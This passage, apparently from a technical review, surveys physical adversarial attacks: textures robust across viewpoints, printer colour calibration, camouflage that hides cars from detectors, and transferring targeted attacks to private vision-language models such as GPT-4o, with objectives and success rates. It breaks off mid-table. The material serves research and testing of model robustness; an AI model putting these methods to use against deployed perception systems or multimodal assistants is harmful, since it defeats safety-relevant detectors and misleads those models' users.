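Suppose an object has six sides and two candidate textures. Texture 1 gives the target label a probability of 97% from five sides and 20% from the back, where the true label has most of the remaining probability. Texture 2 gives the target label 70% from every side.

| | Texture 1 | Texture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 84% | 70% |
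| Average log-probability | −0.29 | −0.36 |
| Lowest log-probability | −1.61 | −0.36 |
| Sides that receive the target label | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

EOT gives texture 1 the higher score, although texture 2 works from every side. Taking logarithms penalises a failed view heavily, as the three-cell example showed, but very high confidence on five sides can still outweigh one failure. Maximising the lowest value instead selects texture 2.

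A texture that works from five sides of an object but fails from the sixth would score 83% in a test that covered the six sides equally. A texture that failed in a sixth of the views, scattered all over the object, would get the same score. The difference might matter a great deal to an attacker or a tester, but a single average, such as the one for the turtle paper's simulated objects, doesn't show it.

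Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured this difference on small flat pictures from CIFAR-10. They gave each kind of transformation $i$ its own loss $F_i$, which falls as the attack improves, and its own weight $w_i$. The $K$ weights add up to one, and the program solves

$$\min_{\delta} \ \max_{w} \ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

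The method used by Wang and colleagues alternates between improving the alteration $\delta$ and giving more weight to the transformations under which it works least well. The last term in the objective, scaled by $\gamma$, pulls the weights towards equality. With a very large $\gamma$ the weights all stay equal, which is EOT, and with $\gamma = 0$ all the weight goes to whichever transformation is currently worst. Wang and colleagues chose a value in between because putting all the weight on the worst transformation makes the search unstable.

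The experiment used six versions of each picture: the original, two mirror images, a brightened copy, one with altered contrast (gamma correction) and a cropped one. Any wrong label counted as a success. With equal weights, the attack succeeded on 85% to 91% of the versions, depending on the classifier, but it succeeded on all six versions for only 56% to 72% of the pictures. Adjusting the weights raised the success rate on all six by 4 to 7 percentage points for each of the four classifiers, and slightly raised the average across versions.

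*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea with chosen labels. The researchers bent 3D shapes to fool classifiers that take point clouds. At each step, their program searched for varied transformations on which the attack did badly, then improved the shape against those instead of random ones. Under rotation, targeted success on three classifiers rose from 76.2% with EOT to 82.5%, from 74.3% to 84.1%, and from 65.7% to 72.4%. The shapes were no more distorted than EOT's. When the researchers 3D-printed and scanned 50 shapes from each method, success on the first classifier was 80.1%, compared with 72.4% for EOT.

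That is good evidence that focusing on hard cases can help even when success is measured by an average. It is weaker evidence about textures, because turning the turtle hides half its colours, which does not happen with a point cloud.

Views from which the chosen label is nearly impossible to force can already weaken an EOT texture. They do more harm here because the search keeps working on them. An attacker then has to narrow the range of views or go back to optimizing something closer to an average.

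### What a wider range costs

Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, as the three-cell texture showed. A recent experiment with projected light roughly indicates the size of this trade-off.

*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) used a projector to shine a faint pattern on real objects. The researchers photographed each scene from 18 positions and built a splat model of it, so that software could predict what a camera would record. They then computed one pattern intended to fool three classifiers at once, using 1 to 18 of the positions, and photographed the result from 20 new ones. The table gives averages over three scenes. Colour change is given in ΔE, a standard measure of how different two colours look.

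| Positions used | Any wrong label | Colour change | Chosen label | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 1.45 | 10.2% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 1.53 | 20.7% | 1.51 |
| 9 | 79.3% | 1.56 | 29.4% | 1.54 |
| 12 | 82.8% | 1.59 | 38.9% | 1.56 |
| 18 | 90.9% | 1.62 | 51.5% | 1.59 |

Going from 1 position to 18 increased the targeted success rate fivefold, while the visible change grew by only 14%. Han and colleagues did not hold the colour change fixed, so some of the gain may come from the stronger pattern rather than the added positions. The targeted success rate was still rising steeply at 18 positions, so adding more might have raised it further.

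This range is also narrower than the paper's term "view-invariant" might suggest. The cameras had to stay in front of the object because the projector lit only that side. Camera positions are published for only one scene, which was one of the scenes in the main experiment. Its test views ran from 57 degrees left to 47 degrees right, at distances of 63 to 75 cm. The scene and the target also mattered a lot. Across the main experiment's five scenes, 18 positions gave a targeted rate of only 32%, and no method got a teddy bear classified as sunscreen.

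### How views get in each other's way

Making one texture work from many viewpoints is hard partly because of how the program updates the texture, according to two recent papers on hiding cars from detectors. Both papers offer remedies.

The first is *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, by Liang and colleagues, which begins with the effect of distance. A nearby car fills many pixels, so the picture samples its texture densely. At three times the distance, the car covers about a ninth as many pixels, and many texture cells fall between the samples. Those cells get no gradient, so a distant view changes only isolated dots of the texture.

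One remedy for views that skip cells is to copy each sampled cell's gradient to the skipped cells nearby. For example, a distant view might sample only the second and fifth cells in a row of six, with gradients of 3 and −1. The ordinary update is (0, 3, 0, 0, −1, 0). Spreading each gradient by one cell makes it (3, 3, 3, −1, −1, −1), which changes two solid patches. Too large a radius does harm because it spreads gradients to parts of the surface where they don't belong.

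The other problem they describe is that gradients from different angles can conflict, like the opposite pushes on cell 2 in the three-cell example. Several views from nearly the same side also repeat one another and count too heavily. To address both problems, the program sorts the views in each batch by loss and starts with the one where the attack is doing worst. It keeps that view's gradient whole, removes from each later gradient any part along the directions already covered, and then averages the results.

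Suppose the gradient for the hardest view would change two cells by (2, 0) and the gradient for an easier view would change them by (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5). The second gradient opposes the first in cell 1, so the program removes that part and keeps (0, 1). The new average is (1, 0.5), which helps the hardest view twice as much as the plain average but slightly hurts the easier view, which the plain average would have left unchanged. The remedy therefore moves the search some way from the average view towards the worst one.

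Liang and colleagues tested both remedies on a simulated car. These are the detectors' average precision scores, so lower means a better attack:

| Remedy | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.75 | 40.95 |
| Copying gradients to skipped cells | 3.45 | 18.33 |
| Removing conflicts between angles | 8.63 | 31.63 |
| Both | 2.16 | 14.57 |

Uneven sampling was evidently the bigger problem. With both remedies, YOLOv3's score stayed between 1.2 and 3.9 at distances from 5 to 15 m, compared with 60 to 91 for the unaltered car.

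The score of 2.16 is an equally weighted average over eight camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, which hides a weakness at low elevations. The score was zero at 15 degrees and above, but 12.53 at 0 degrees. Liang and colleagues attribute this to features without camouflage, such as the tyres, which are easiest to see from low down. Another car's camera would also be at roughly that height.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) preserves the texture on parts of the car that the current view doesn't show. Like many camouflage attacks, its method penalises sharp colour changes between neighbouring texture cells, because cameras lose fine speckle. The penalty applies to the whole texture at every step, but the detector's gradient reaches only the visible part, so while the program works on the right-hand doors, the penalty smooths away the pattern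 already found for the left. The method prevents this with a mask that blocks all changes to hidden cells.

Liu, Wang and colleagues count a success when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. Their views covered distances from 5 to 40 m. Without the mask, success fell from 76.8% to 66.6% on the detectors used to compute the pattern, and by 8.5 and 9.7 points on two groups of other detectors. Dropping the smoothing altogether was worse, at 63.7% on the first group, so it is worth keeping and confining to the visible side. (The turtle's objective avoids this fault. It measures colour change in the rendered pictures, so a hidden cell has no gradient from either term.)

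They also found that earlier camouflage methods did worst when the car was seen from the side and low down, and suggest this is because those methods concentrated their patterns on the front and rear. Their own method hides random blocks of the texture at each step, which forces it to spread the pattern over the whole car. Without this step, results were 6 to 7 points worse.

Neither paper tested a chosen label on a classifier. The uneven sampling and the hidden cells are geometric problems, so their remedies should also work for an attack like the turtle's. The effect of removing conflicts between angles is harder to predict. Forcing a chosen label probably creates more conflict between views than hiding an object does, so removing conflicts may help more, but there may also be more cases in which helping one view harms another.

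### Seen and unseen views of a splat model

An attack can also work well on the views it was given and much less well between them. Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) show this in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. They took 41 photographs of each of eight objects, including an apple, a suitcase and a fire hydrant. They altered the object in each photograph separately to make CLIP err in any way, then built a splat model from 35 of the altered photographs. They rendered the model from those 35 camera positions and from the six held back.

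| Pictures of the model | CLIP correct, unaltered | CLIP correct, altered |
|---|---|---|
| From the 35 positions used | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| From the 6 positions held back | 91.2% | 35.4% |

Average accuracy fell by 83 points from the viewpoints used in the attack and by 56 points from new ones. The attack was untargeted, so these figures don't show whether any single wrong label would have held across both sets. Results also varied widely between objects. CLIP recognised the altered hydrant in 8.5% of pictures from the viewpoints used and in five of the six from new ones, but it never recognised the altered suitcase from either set. Each object had only six new views, so one picture changes an object's score on that set by about 17 points.

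The likely cause is that the procedure altered each photograph separately, without requiring one pattern to work from every viewpoint. The splats' direction-dependent colours could then reproduce each alteration near its original viewpoint and blend the alterations in between. Zeybey and colleagues did not test this explanation. Repeating the experiment with one fixed colour per splat would test it.

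### Tracing a failure to its cause

If an object gets its target label from most directions but not from one side, it helps to check first whether the classifier recognises the unaltered object from that side. If it doesn't, too little of the object may be visible from there. If it does, the attacker can compute a texture for that side alone. If this works, the other views probably outweighed that side, or the random draws rarely included it, and giving it more weight may help. If it fails, the side probably has too little paintable surface, as when a car is viewed from tyre height, or the limit on visible change is too tight.

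An object can be expected to stop producing the chosen label at distances outside the range covered during optimization. Failure at a distance within that range suggests that the sampling was too sparse or that the pattern's detail is too fine for the camera to resolve. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks robots with textured objects, builds a coarse pattern first and then adds fine detail.

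An attack that succeeds only on the views it was optimized on usually used too few views or never changed them, as in the *MeshAdv* test of new camera angles. Testing on new views drawn by the same rule reveals the problem, and the usual fix is to draw new views at every optimization step. If the texture passes that test but still fails in photographs, the simulated distribution has left out some effect of the printer, the light or the camera.

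## Printing the object and photographing it

Printing the optimised texture in coloured plastic and photographing the result both change its colours. Athalye and colleagues used commercial full-colour 3D printing and found significant colour errors, which they illustrated with a printed model beside its digital texture and a laser printout of the same texture. The errors also varied from one print to the next, so measuring them once would not have been enough.

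### How far printed colours miss

No printer can reproduce every colour that a file can contain. The range of colours it can print, called its gamut, depends on its inks and the material, and colours outside the gamut are printed as other colours inside it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this change for flat decals by printing and scanning a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, and found that the average strength of colour fell by about 46%.

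Solid objects can be printed with more accurate colour. *Design-Intent Compilation for Heterogeneous Fabrication* (Wade, Beck and MacCurdy, 2026) compares prints of a mountain scene made by material jetting, which deposits tiny drops of resin, and by filament printing, which lays down strands of melted plastic. The table gives colour errors in ΔE₀₀, a refined version of distance in LAB. The smallest difference people notice is about 1.

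| Process | Test print | Colour error |
|---|---|---|
| Material jetting, 2017 | Four single colours | 2.9 to 6.2 |
| Material jetting, 2026 | Mountain scene, two methods | 3.14 and 3.19 (means) |
| Filament printing | Mountain scene, two methods | 11.73 and 16.63 (means) |
| Flat decal printing, 2026 | Chart of 216 colours | 14.4 (median) |

The 2017 figures come from *Redefining A in RGBA*, which used a laboratory printing method, so good colour was possible at about the time of the turtle, though not necessarily from a commercial service. The table is a poor guide to which printer is best. The chart included the most vivid colours, which are the hardest to print, and Wade and colleagues blurred both the photograph and the original before comparing them, so fine speckle had little effect on the results. They also printed a flat scene, whereas on a turtle the same ink may look different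 on the shell and under a flipper. *Color appearance in rotational material jetting* investigates layer thickness, position on the printer's tray and surface finish as possible causes of colour variation.

Even a colour error of 3 is large compared with a faint attack such as the projected patterns in *VIPA*, which changed colours by only about 1.6 on a similar scale.

### Making the errors part of the random views

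Athalye and colleagues didn't try to correct the printer. They added its errors to the random transformations, so that EOT would look for a texture that worked in spite of them. For the printed objects they kept the simulated ranges of rotation, distance, shift and flat background colour, and added these:

| Source of error | Range |
|---|---|
| Lighting, multiplier | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Lighting, shift | −0.15 to 0.15 |
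| Each colour channel, multiplier | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel, shift | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Camera noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 |

The channel errors stand for the printer and differ between red, green and blue.

Take a spot on the texture with a red value of 0.60. The paper doesn't state the order of the steps, so assume that the channel error comes before the lighting and that each multiplication comes before its shift. At the dark extreme,

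$$0.60 \times 0.7 - 0.15 = 0.27, \qquad 0.27 \times 0.5 - 0.15 = -0.015$$

and at the bright extreme,

$$0.60 \times 1.3 + 0.15 = 0.93, \qquad 0.93 \times 2.0 + 0.15 = 2.01$$

After clipping to the allowed range, the spot can end up anywhere from 0 to 1, even without camera noise. Such extremes are rare, but ordinary draws also move the value a long way. Before clipping, it averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.33. (The average is above 0.60 because the lighting multiplier, drawn evenly between 0.5 and 2.0, brightens the picture two times out of three.)

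An attack therefore can't depend on the exact colour of any spot, but differences between spots are more reliable. Suppose each random draw applies to the whole picture, and a spot with a red value of 0.60 lies beside one with 0.40. The shifts change both spots equally, so they don't affect the difference. The multipliers scale it by between 0.35 and 2.6, so a difference of 0.20 ends up between 0.07 and 0.52. The brighter spot stays brighter unless clipping makes the two equal. A difference between channels at a single spot is much less reliable, because each channel has its own error. A spot with red 0.60 and green 0.50 can easily come out with more green than red.

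Noise also limits how small the spots can be. At its strongest, it has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel, which would hide a contrast of 0.07 between two single pixels. Averaged over a patch of 100 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the same contrast is clear. The pattern must therefore use contrasts between larger areas. Blur in the printer and the camera is another reason to use larger areas.

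This is a crude model of a photograph. The lighting shift brightens the whole image, but a glossy surface adds a white highlight in only one place. A printer with dull inks weakens vivid colours more than greys, which one multiplier per channel can't reproduce. The model was still good enough for the turtle to get its target label in 82 of 100 photographs, and Athalye and colleagues show the turtle classified as a rifle in three very different kinds of light. They don't report how much each range contributed, so some may have been wider than necessary.

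### Keeping to colours the printer can make

An attacker can instead restrict the texture to printable colours. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. They added a non-printability score to the loss, which *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{c \in p} \ \min_{c' \in C} \ \|c - c'\|^2$$

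The score sums the squared distance from each colour $c$ in the pattern $p$ to the nearest colour in $C$, a list of colours the printer can produce. A pure green of (0, 1, 0) whose nearest printable colour is (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) adds 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22. Minimising the score along with the attack's loss moves the pattern towards printable colours.

A printer can also get the colours within its gamut wrong, so Sharif and colleagues made a colour map as well. If a requested red of 0.60 prints as 0.50, the map gives the value to request to get 0.60. *TRAP* (2026), which uses printed patches to attack models that control robots, updates this method. It printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to predict how each colour would look once printed and photographed. The attack applies that prediction during optimisation, so it works with approximately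 the colours the camera will record.

Measuring the printer means the attack doesn't have to withstand errors that this printer never makes. But each printer and material needs its own measurement, and a map is only useful if the next print comes out like the last one. Athalye and colleagues say they used random errors because their printer's colours varied. The two methods can also be combined, with a map handling the predictable part of the error and random draws handling the rest.

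Shrestha and colleagues tested how much limiting an attack to printable colours weakens it, using vehicle-roof decals meant to make models miss the vehicle in aerial images. They optimised one decal with an assumed, evenly spaced set of colours and another with colours from their measured chart, keeping the other 17 recorded settings the same, and repeated each run three times. During optimisation, they also randomly varied the ink, surface and light for both decals.

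The effect of using measured instead of assumed colours depended on the model under attack. Average success rose from 65.5% to 77.5% against DeepLabv3-R101, which marks the pixels that belong to vehicles, but fell from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg, which finds whatever a written prompt describes. The detector YOLOv8n missed few vehicles, 6.2% with the assumed colours and 4.4% with the measured ones.

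These tests used simulated pictures, in which the first decal kept colours that the printer couldn't have produced, so they probably overstate how well it works. They show that limiting a decal to printable colours doesn't always make it less effective. Tests with eleven other palettes didn't support Shrestha and colleagues' suspicion that duller colours or a smaller choice of colours might explain the gains. The particular hues seemed to matter more, since three palettes with matching numbers of colours, lightness and colour strength, but random hues, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6% against one model.

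They then printed the decal with measured colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, the detector never lost the vehicle. They calculate an upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

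The simulated rate was 12.1%, so this test doesn't show whether printing weakened the attack. The test is even weaker than calculated because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Treating each pose as one trial raises the limit to about 35%.

### How visible the printed change is

Athalye and colleagues say that many of their examples look identical to the originals but that others have noticeable changes. Their definition of success allows such changes as long as people can still recognise the object. They predicted that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its gamut, would have allowed smaller changes. This follows from the arithmetic above, because if the multipliers can shrink a contrast to about a third, the texture has to start with enough contrast to still work after that reduction.

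Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried to avoid this drawback by including a real printer and camera in the optimisation. At each step they printed the current pictures, photographed the sheet with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier, ResNet-50, to measure how well the attack worked once printed. Because the printing step can't be differentiated, they calculated the gradient as if the photograph were identical to the file. The approximation is reasonable because brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same spot in the photograph, and their attack uses only the direction of each change, not its size.

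The classifier correctly labelled five of the six pictures tested when they were printed unaltered. The attack aimed for any wrong label and took 12 small steps.

| Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct on paper, ordinary attack | Correct on paper, printer in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A limit of 4 is very small, and Xu and colleagues describe the result as imperceptible. Before printing, the altered files often failed to fool the classifier, which still labeled three of the six correctly at that limit, so the method had fitted the changes to this printer and camera. But six flat pictures can't establish a general success rate, and the experiment didn't try to force a chosen label.

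Using the same method on a turtle would be much more laborious, because each step would need a new 3D print and photographs from many sides, and a renderer would have to map each pixel to its spot on the texture. Xu and colleagues combined their method with a differentiable renderer in CARLA, a driving simulator. A patch with changes of at most 8 reduced a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%, but they tested it only in the simulator.

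### Simulating the light

Modelling light better can also narrow the gap between the file and the photograph. *R-PGA*, Lou and colleagues' splat-based camouflage method, separates the surface's own colour from the light on it. It also uses photographs of a real object to estimate how metallic the surface is and which way it faces at each point. When the light on the object changes, a second program, trained on simulated scenes, changes the background to match.

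The method also searches for conditions in which the pattern fails. It divides the possible combinations of angle, distance and light into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After testing bin $i$ and getting the loss $L$, it updates the score and uses all the scores to choose what to try next:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\, s_i + 0.5\, L, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The program picks a bin about 2.7 times as often as one whose score is a point lower. Every bin starts with a high score, so the program tries many bins before it concentrates on the hard ones. Like the min-max methods for choosing viewpoints, this shifts the search from the average case towards the worst, but it also includes lighting.

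In simulation, the full method reduced average precision across six detectors to 6.8%. Modelling surface colour separately from light helped most, since average precision was 12.6% without it, compared with 10.7% without the matching backgrounds and 9.7% without the search for hard conditions.

Lou and colleagues then printed the patterns on stickers for a 1:24 model car. They took about 1,200 photographs per method from all around the car, at distances of 20 to 50 cm, which correspond to roughly 5 to 12 m from a real one. These are the average precision scores of YOLOv3, the detector used to compute their pattern, in per cent:

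| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| GRAC | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 | 62.7 |
| GCAC | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| ACTIVE | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
| R-PGA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 28.4 |

GCAC is the method from the previous section that copies gradients to skipped texture cells and removes conflicts between angles. Its pattern worked well in normal light but barely at all in low light. A pattern that works from many angles can therefore still depend heavily on lighting. Including light in the optimisation doesn't guarantee success, because GRAC does this and did just as badly in low light.

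R-PGA had the best score in every column. Lou and colleagues reported a lead of 6.12 points, but they calculated it against RAUCA-E2E, and ACTIVE had a better average. R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE is 4.4 points, measured on a single model of car.

Researchers disagree about how much worse attacks still perform outside simulation. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that better differentiable renderers have largely solved the problem, while Lou and colleagues call current methods brittle when light and viewpoint change. The R-PGA results fit the second view better. Against YOLOv3, the pattern cut average precision by 96% in simulation, from 52.5% to 2.3%, but by only 69% in the photographs. The two sets of pictures also differ in distance and weather, so printing and photography may account for only part of the difference.

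## Reaching the chosen label on a model that cannot be inspected

The turtle attack relied on full access to Inception-v3, but someone who wants a chosen label from a company's private model can usually only send it pictures and read its answers. Researchers call this the black-box setting. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 works on the weaknesses of models that take in pictures or sound as well as text. Of these, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume full access.

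Attackers usually compute the texture on a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the private one, and then test it on the private model. If it also works there, the attack has transferred.

### Why an error carries over more easily than a chosen label

Take the cat from the earlier example, with raw scores of 5.0 for "tabby cat", 4.6 for "Egyptian cat" and 1.0 for "guacamole", and suppose that two models both give the picture these scores. On the surrogate, the most efficient change closes the gap to "guacamole" at a rate of 2 per unit, so 2 units close the whole gap of 4.0. The second model is just as sensitive, but its most efficient change points in another direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, a change of length $d$ computed on the surrogate closes the second model's gap by

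$$2d\cos\theta$$

With $\cos\theta = 0.25$, the 2-unit change that succeeds on the surrogate closes only 1.0 of the gap on the second model. The attacker would need a change four times as large, and if the two directions were perpendicular, no size would be enough.

The same 2 units can still cause an error. Suppose the second model's gap to "Egyptian cat" shrinks by at most 1 per unit of change, and the cosine is again 0.25. The 2 units then shrink the gap by 0.5. The gap was only 0.4, so the second model answers "Egyptian cat". That answer is wrong but isn't the label the attacker chose, so the attack has transferred only as an untargeted attack.

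A picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and in a space that large two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. An attack therefore transfers only to the extent that the two models have learned something in common. Models share many confusions because they learn from similar photographs, and tabbies look like Egyptian cats in all of them. This fits Ozbulak's result that most of the altered pictures that fooled a second model received a label that had already ranked near the top. But the training photographs don't include cats labelled guacamole, so nothing in training makes two models agree on what such a cat would look like. This explanation is plausible but is not a measurement. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation, that an attack aimed at a surrogate's final output ties the alteration to that model's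 decision boundary, the border in the space of pictures where its answer changes.

Tests on commercial models show the expected gap between causing any error and forcing chosen content. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered 100 pictures using a single surrogate, the classifier ResNet-50, and accepted any error. When the models were asked for the main object in each picture, the strongest version of the attack succeeded 75% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 82% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack that also used one surrogate but aimed for chosen content, and it succeeded on only 2% of pictures against GPT-4o. The two tests used different pictures and methods, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

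### Colouring through a radiance field

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* presents the first attack designed to carry a chosen label from one classifier to another on a solid object. The attack, called TT3D, starts from photographs of the object instead of a finished 3D model. From these it builds a neural radiance field, a function that gives the colour and density at any point in space. In the version used here, a 3D grid stores lists of numbers called features, and a small neural network turns the features into colours. The colour at a point $x$ on the surface is

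$$c(x) = N\big(g(x; \Theta_g);\ \Theta_N\big)$$

where $g$ looks up the features near $x$, $N$ is the small network, and $\Theta_g$ and $\Theta_N$ are the numbers that the two contain. A second grid and network describe the shape. The program extracts a mesh from the shape once, at the beginning, and colours each corner using the formula.

An ordinary mesh attack would now change the colour of each corner separately. TT3D changes $\Theta_g$ and $\Theta_N$ and recomputes all the colours from them. It also moves the corners slightly. At each step it lowers

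$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid I_v)\big] + \beta R$$

where $I_v$ is a picture of the altered object from a random view $v$. The penalty $R$ grows with the difference between pictures of the altered and the original object, with the distance the corners have moved and with the roughness of the surface. The weight $\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the turtle's objective, and averaging over random views makes this a form of EOT.

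The grid restricts the search because a point between grid positions gets a blend of the features stored around it, so each stored feature affects the colour of a whole neighbourhood. Suppose two adjacent corners are equally close to one grid position, and the surrogate's gradient would brighten one and darken the other at the same rate. Colouring the corners directly would leave a light speck beside a dark one. With the grid, both changes apply to the same stored number and cancel. If the gradient would brighten both corners, the changes add up and the whole patch brightens. The small network spreads changes further because it uses the same weights to colour the entire surface, so adjusting them recolours every part with similar features.

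Fine speckle is probably tuned to how one model processes pixels, while a broad pattern is more likely to resemble something that several models have learned. The published pictures fit this explanation. Direct colouring covered the objects in noise, while TT3D produced patterns that look like real surface markings.

The experiments used 100 objects from 30 categories, with randomly chosen ImageNet labels as targets. The target for one loaf of bread was "stove". The researchers used ResNet-101 to compute each object's alteration, sampled 100 random views, and counted how many received the target label from ResNet-101 and from ten other classifiers.

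| What the attack changed | ResNet-101 | Ten other classifiers, mean | Ten other classifiers, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh colours and shape | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.8–8.7% |
| Small network only | 56.9% | 33.0% | 22.9–56.2% |
| Grid only | 80.9% | 52.9% | 37.3–80.6% |
| Grid and network (TT3D) | 89.0% | 65.4% | 51.5–89.1% |

The mesh attack almost always succeeded on the surrogate but rarely on the other classifiers. TT3D scored 11 points lower than the mesh attack on the surrogate and 62 points higher on the others. Restricting the search can't fully explain this difference, because changing only the small network restricts the search most, yet it gave the worst results of the three field-based attacks on every classifier.

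The mesh attack in the first row is an extended version of *MeshAdv*. The researchers put no limit on its colour changes, which gave it more freedom than TT3D but also more opportunity to overfit. It altered the objects more than TT3D did (0.19 compared with 0.12 on a learned measure of visible difference), so TT3D's advantage doesn't come from stronger colours. A mesh attack with a penalty on sharp colour changes would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have shown whether the radiance field matters or whether any smooth pattern would work as well.

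Some of TT3D's transfer comes from changing the object's shape. With colour changes alone, the mean success rate on the other classifiers was 61.1%, with a range of 50% to 79%. Changing the shape as well helped most on DenseNet-121, where it raised the rate from 73% to 89%.

Transfer also depends on the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 in place of ResNet-101, TT3D reached its target in 96.7% of views on the surrogate but only 36% to 71% on the other classifiers, with a mean of 51%. A better score on the surrogate therefore doesn't predict better transfer. The visibility of the changes has a more predictable effect. With $\beta$ at a tenth of its usual value, the objects looked less natural and most of the classifiers gave the target label in over 80% of views. At ten times the usual value, the rate stayed above 30% on all of them.

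### Other renderers, other tasks and twenty prints

The attack and the tests so far had both used the same renderer, Nvdiffrast. The researchers then redrew the ResNet-101 objects in MeshLab and Blender, which the attack had never used. On the ten other classifiers, the mean success rate fell from 65% to 49% with MeshLab and 48% with Blender. On ResNet-101 itself, it fell from 89% to 61% with MeshLab and 84% with Blender. The paper describes this as no significant loss, which understates the drop of up to 17 points on the other classifiers. The reshaped *MeshAdv* objects did much worse, losing almost all of their chosen labels in a second renderer.

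Two further tests, both on plain white backgrounds, used tasks other than classification. The first used a zero-shot detector, which searches an image for whatever is named in a written prompt. It detected the target with more than 50% confidence in 76.9% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the same rate for the unaltered objects. If the prompt named only the target, the detector might sometimes have labeled a single object on a white background as the target even without an attack.

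In the second test, BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, described three views of each of the 100 objects. The target label appeared in 97 of the 300 captions (32.3%). This rate is lower but more persuasive, because BLIP could have written anything and a caption for a loaf of bread would be unlikely to mention a stove by chance.

The researchers also printed twenty of the objects, ten computed on each surrogate. They filmed each print on three backgrounds by circling it with a phone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 frames per object and background. The surrogate used to compute each object gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the background and the surrogate. The turtle's 82% falls within this range, and both results come from testing on a model whose gradients the attack had used.

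Transfer from the prints was weaker and much less even:

| Surrogate | On the surrogate | Ten other classifiers, mean | Ten other classifiers, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76–92% | 52% | 21–90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79–85% | 38% | 21–77% |

ResNet-50 assigned the same ten prints their target labels in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another. Inception-v3, the turtle's classifier, assigned the target label in 48% to 70% of frames, although it was not used to compute the textures. Each background's rate covers 2,000 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical and the frames show only ten objects, so one object that always failed would lower a rate by ten points.

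This is good evidence that a printed object can make a classifier output a chosen label even when the object's maker never inspected that classifier. But all eleven classifiers use ImageNet's labels and were probably trained on much the same photographs, so they had more in common than a public classifier and a company's private model are likely to have.

### Aiming at a picture instead of a label

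People now send photographs to large vision-language models, which answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model uses them to write the answer. An attacker therefore chooses a target picture and tries to make the model describe the altered picture as if it were the target.

The private models' encoders are out of reach, but CLIP and similar encoders are public, and attackers use several of them together as surrogates. Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

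$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(t(x+\delta)),\ f_m(t'(x_{\text{tar}}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_m$ is one of $M$ public encoders, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target picture, and the cosine measures how similar two sets of features are. The random transformations $t$ and $t'$ crop each picture and enlarge the crop. The formula is EOT with crops in place of viewpoints, and it also averages over models.

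Li and colleagues found that the crops were essential. Matching the two whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the private models. As with the mesh attack, the search overfits the surrogate and the result does not work on other models.

To score a result, Li and colleagues had the private model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then had another language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. M-Attack succeeded on 95 of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, while the best earlier method they tested succeeded on 42.

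Several groups have since improved on it:

| Attack | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Google model |
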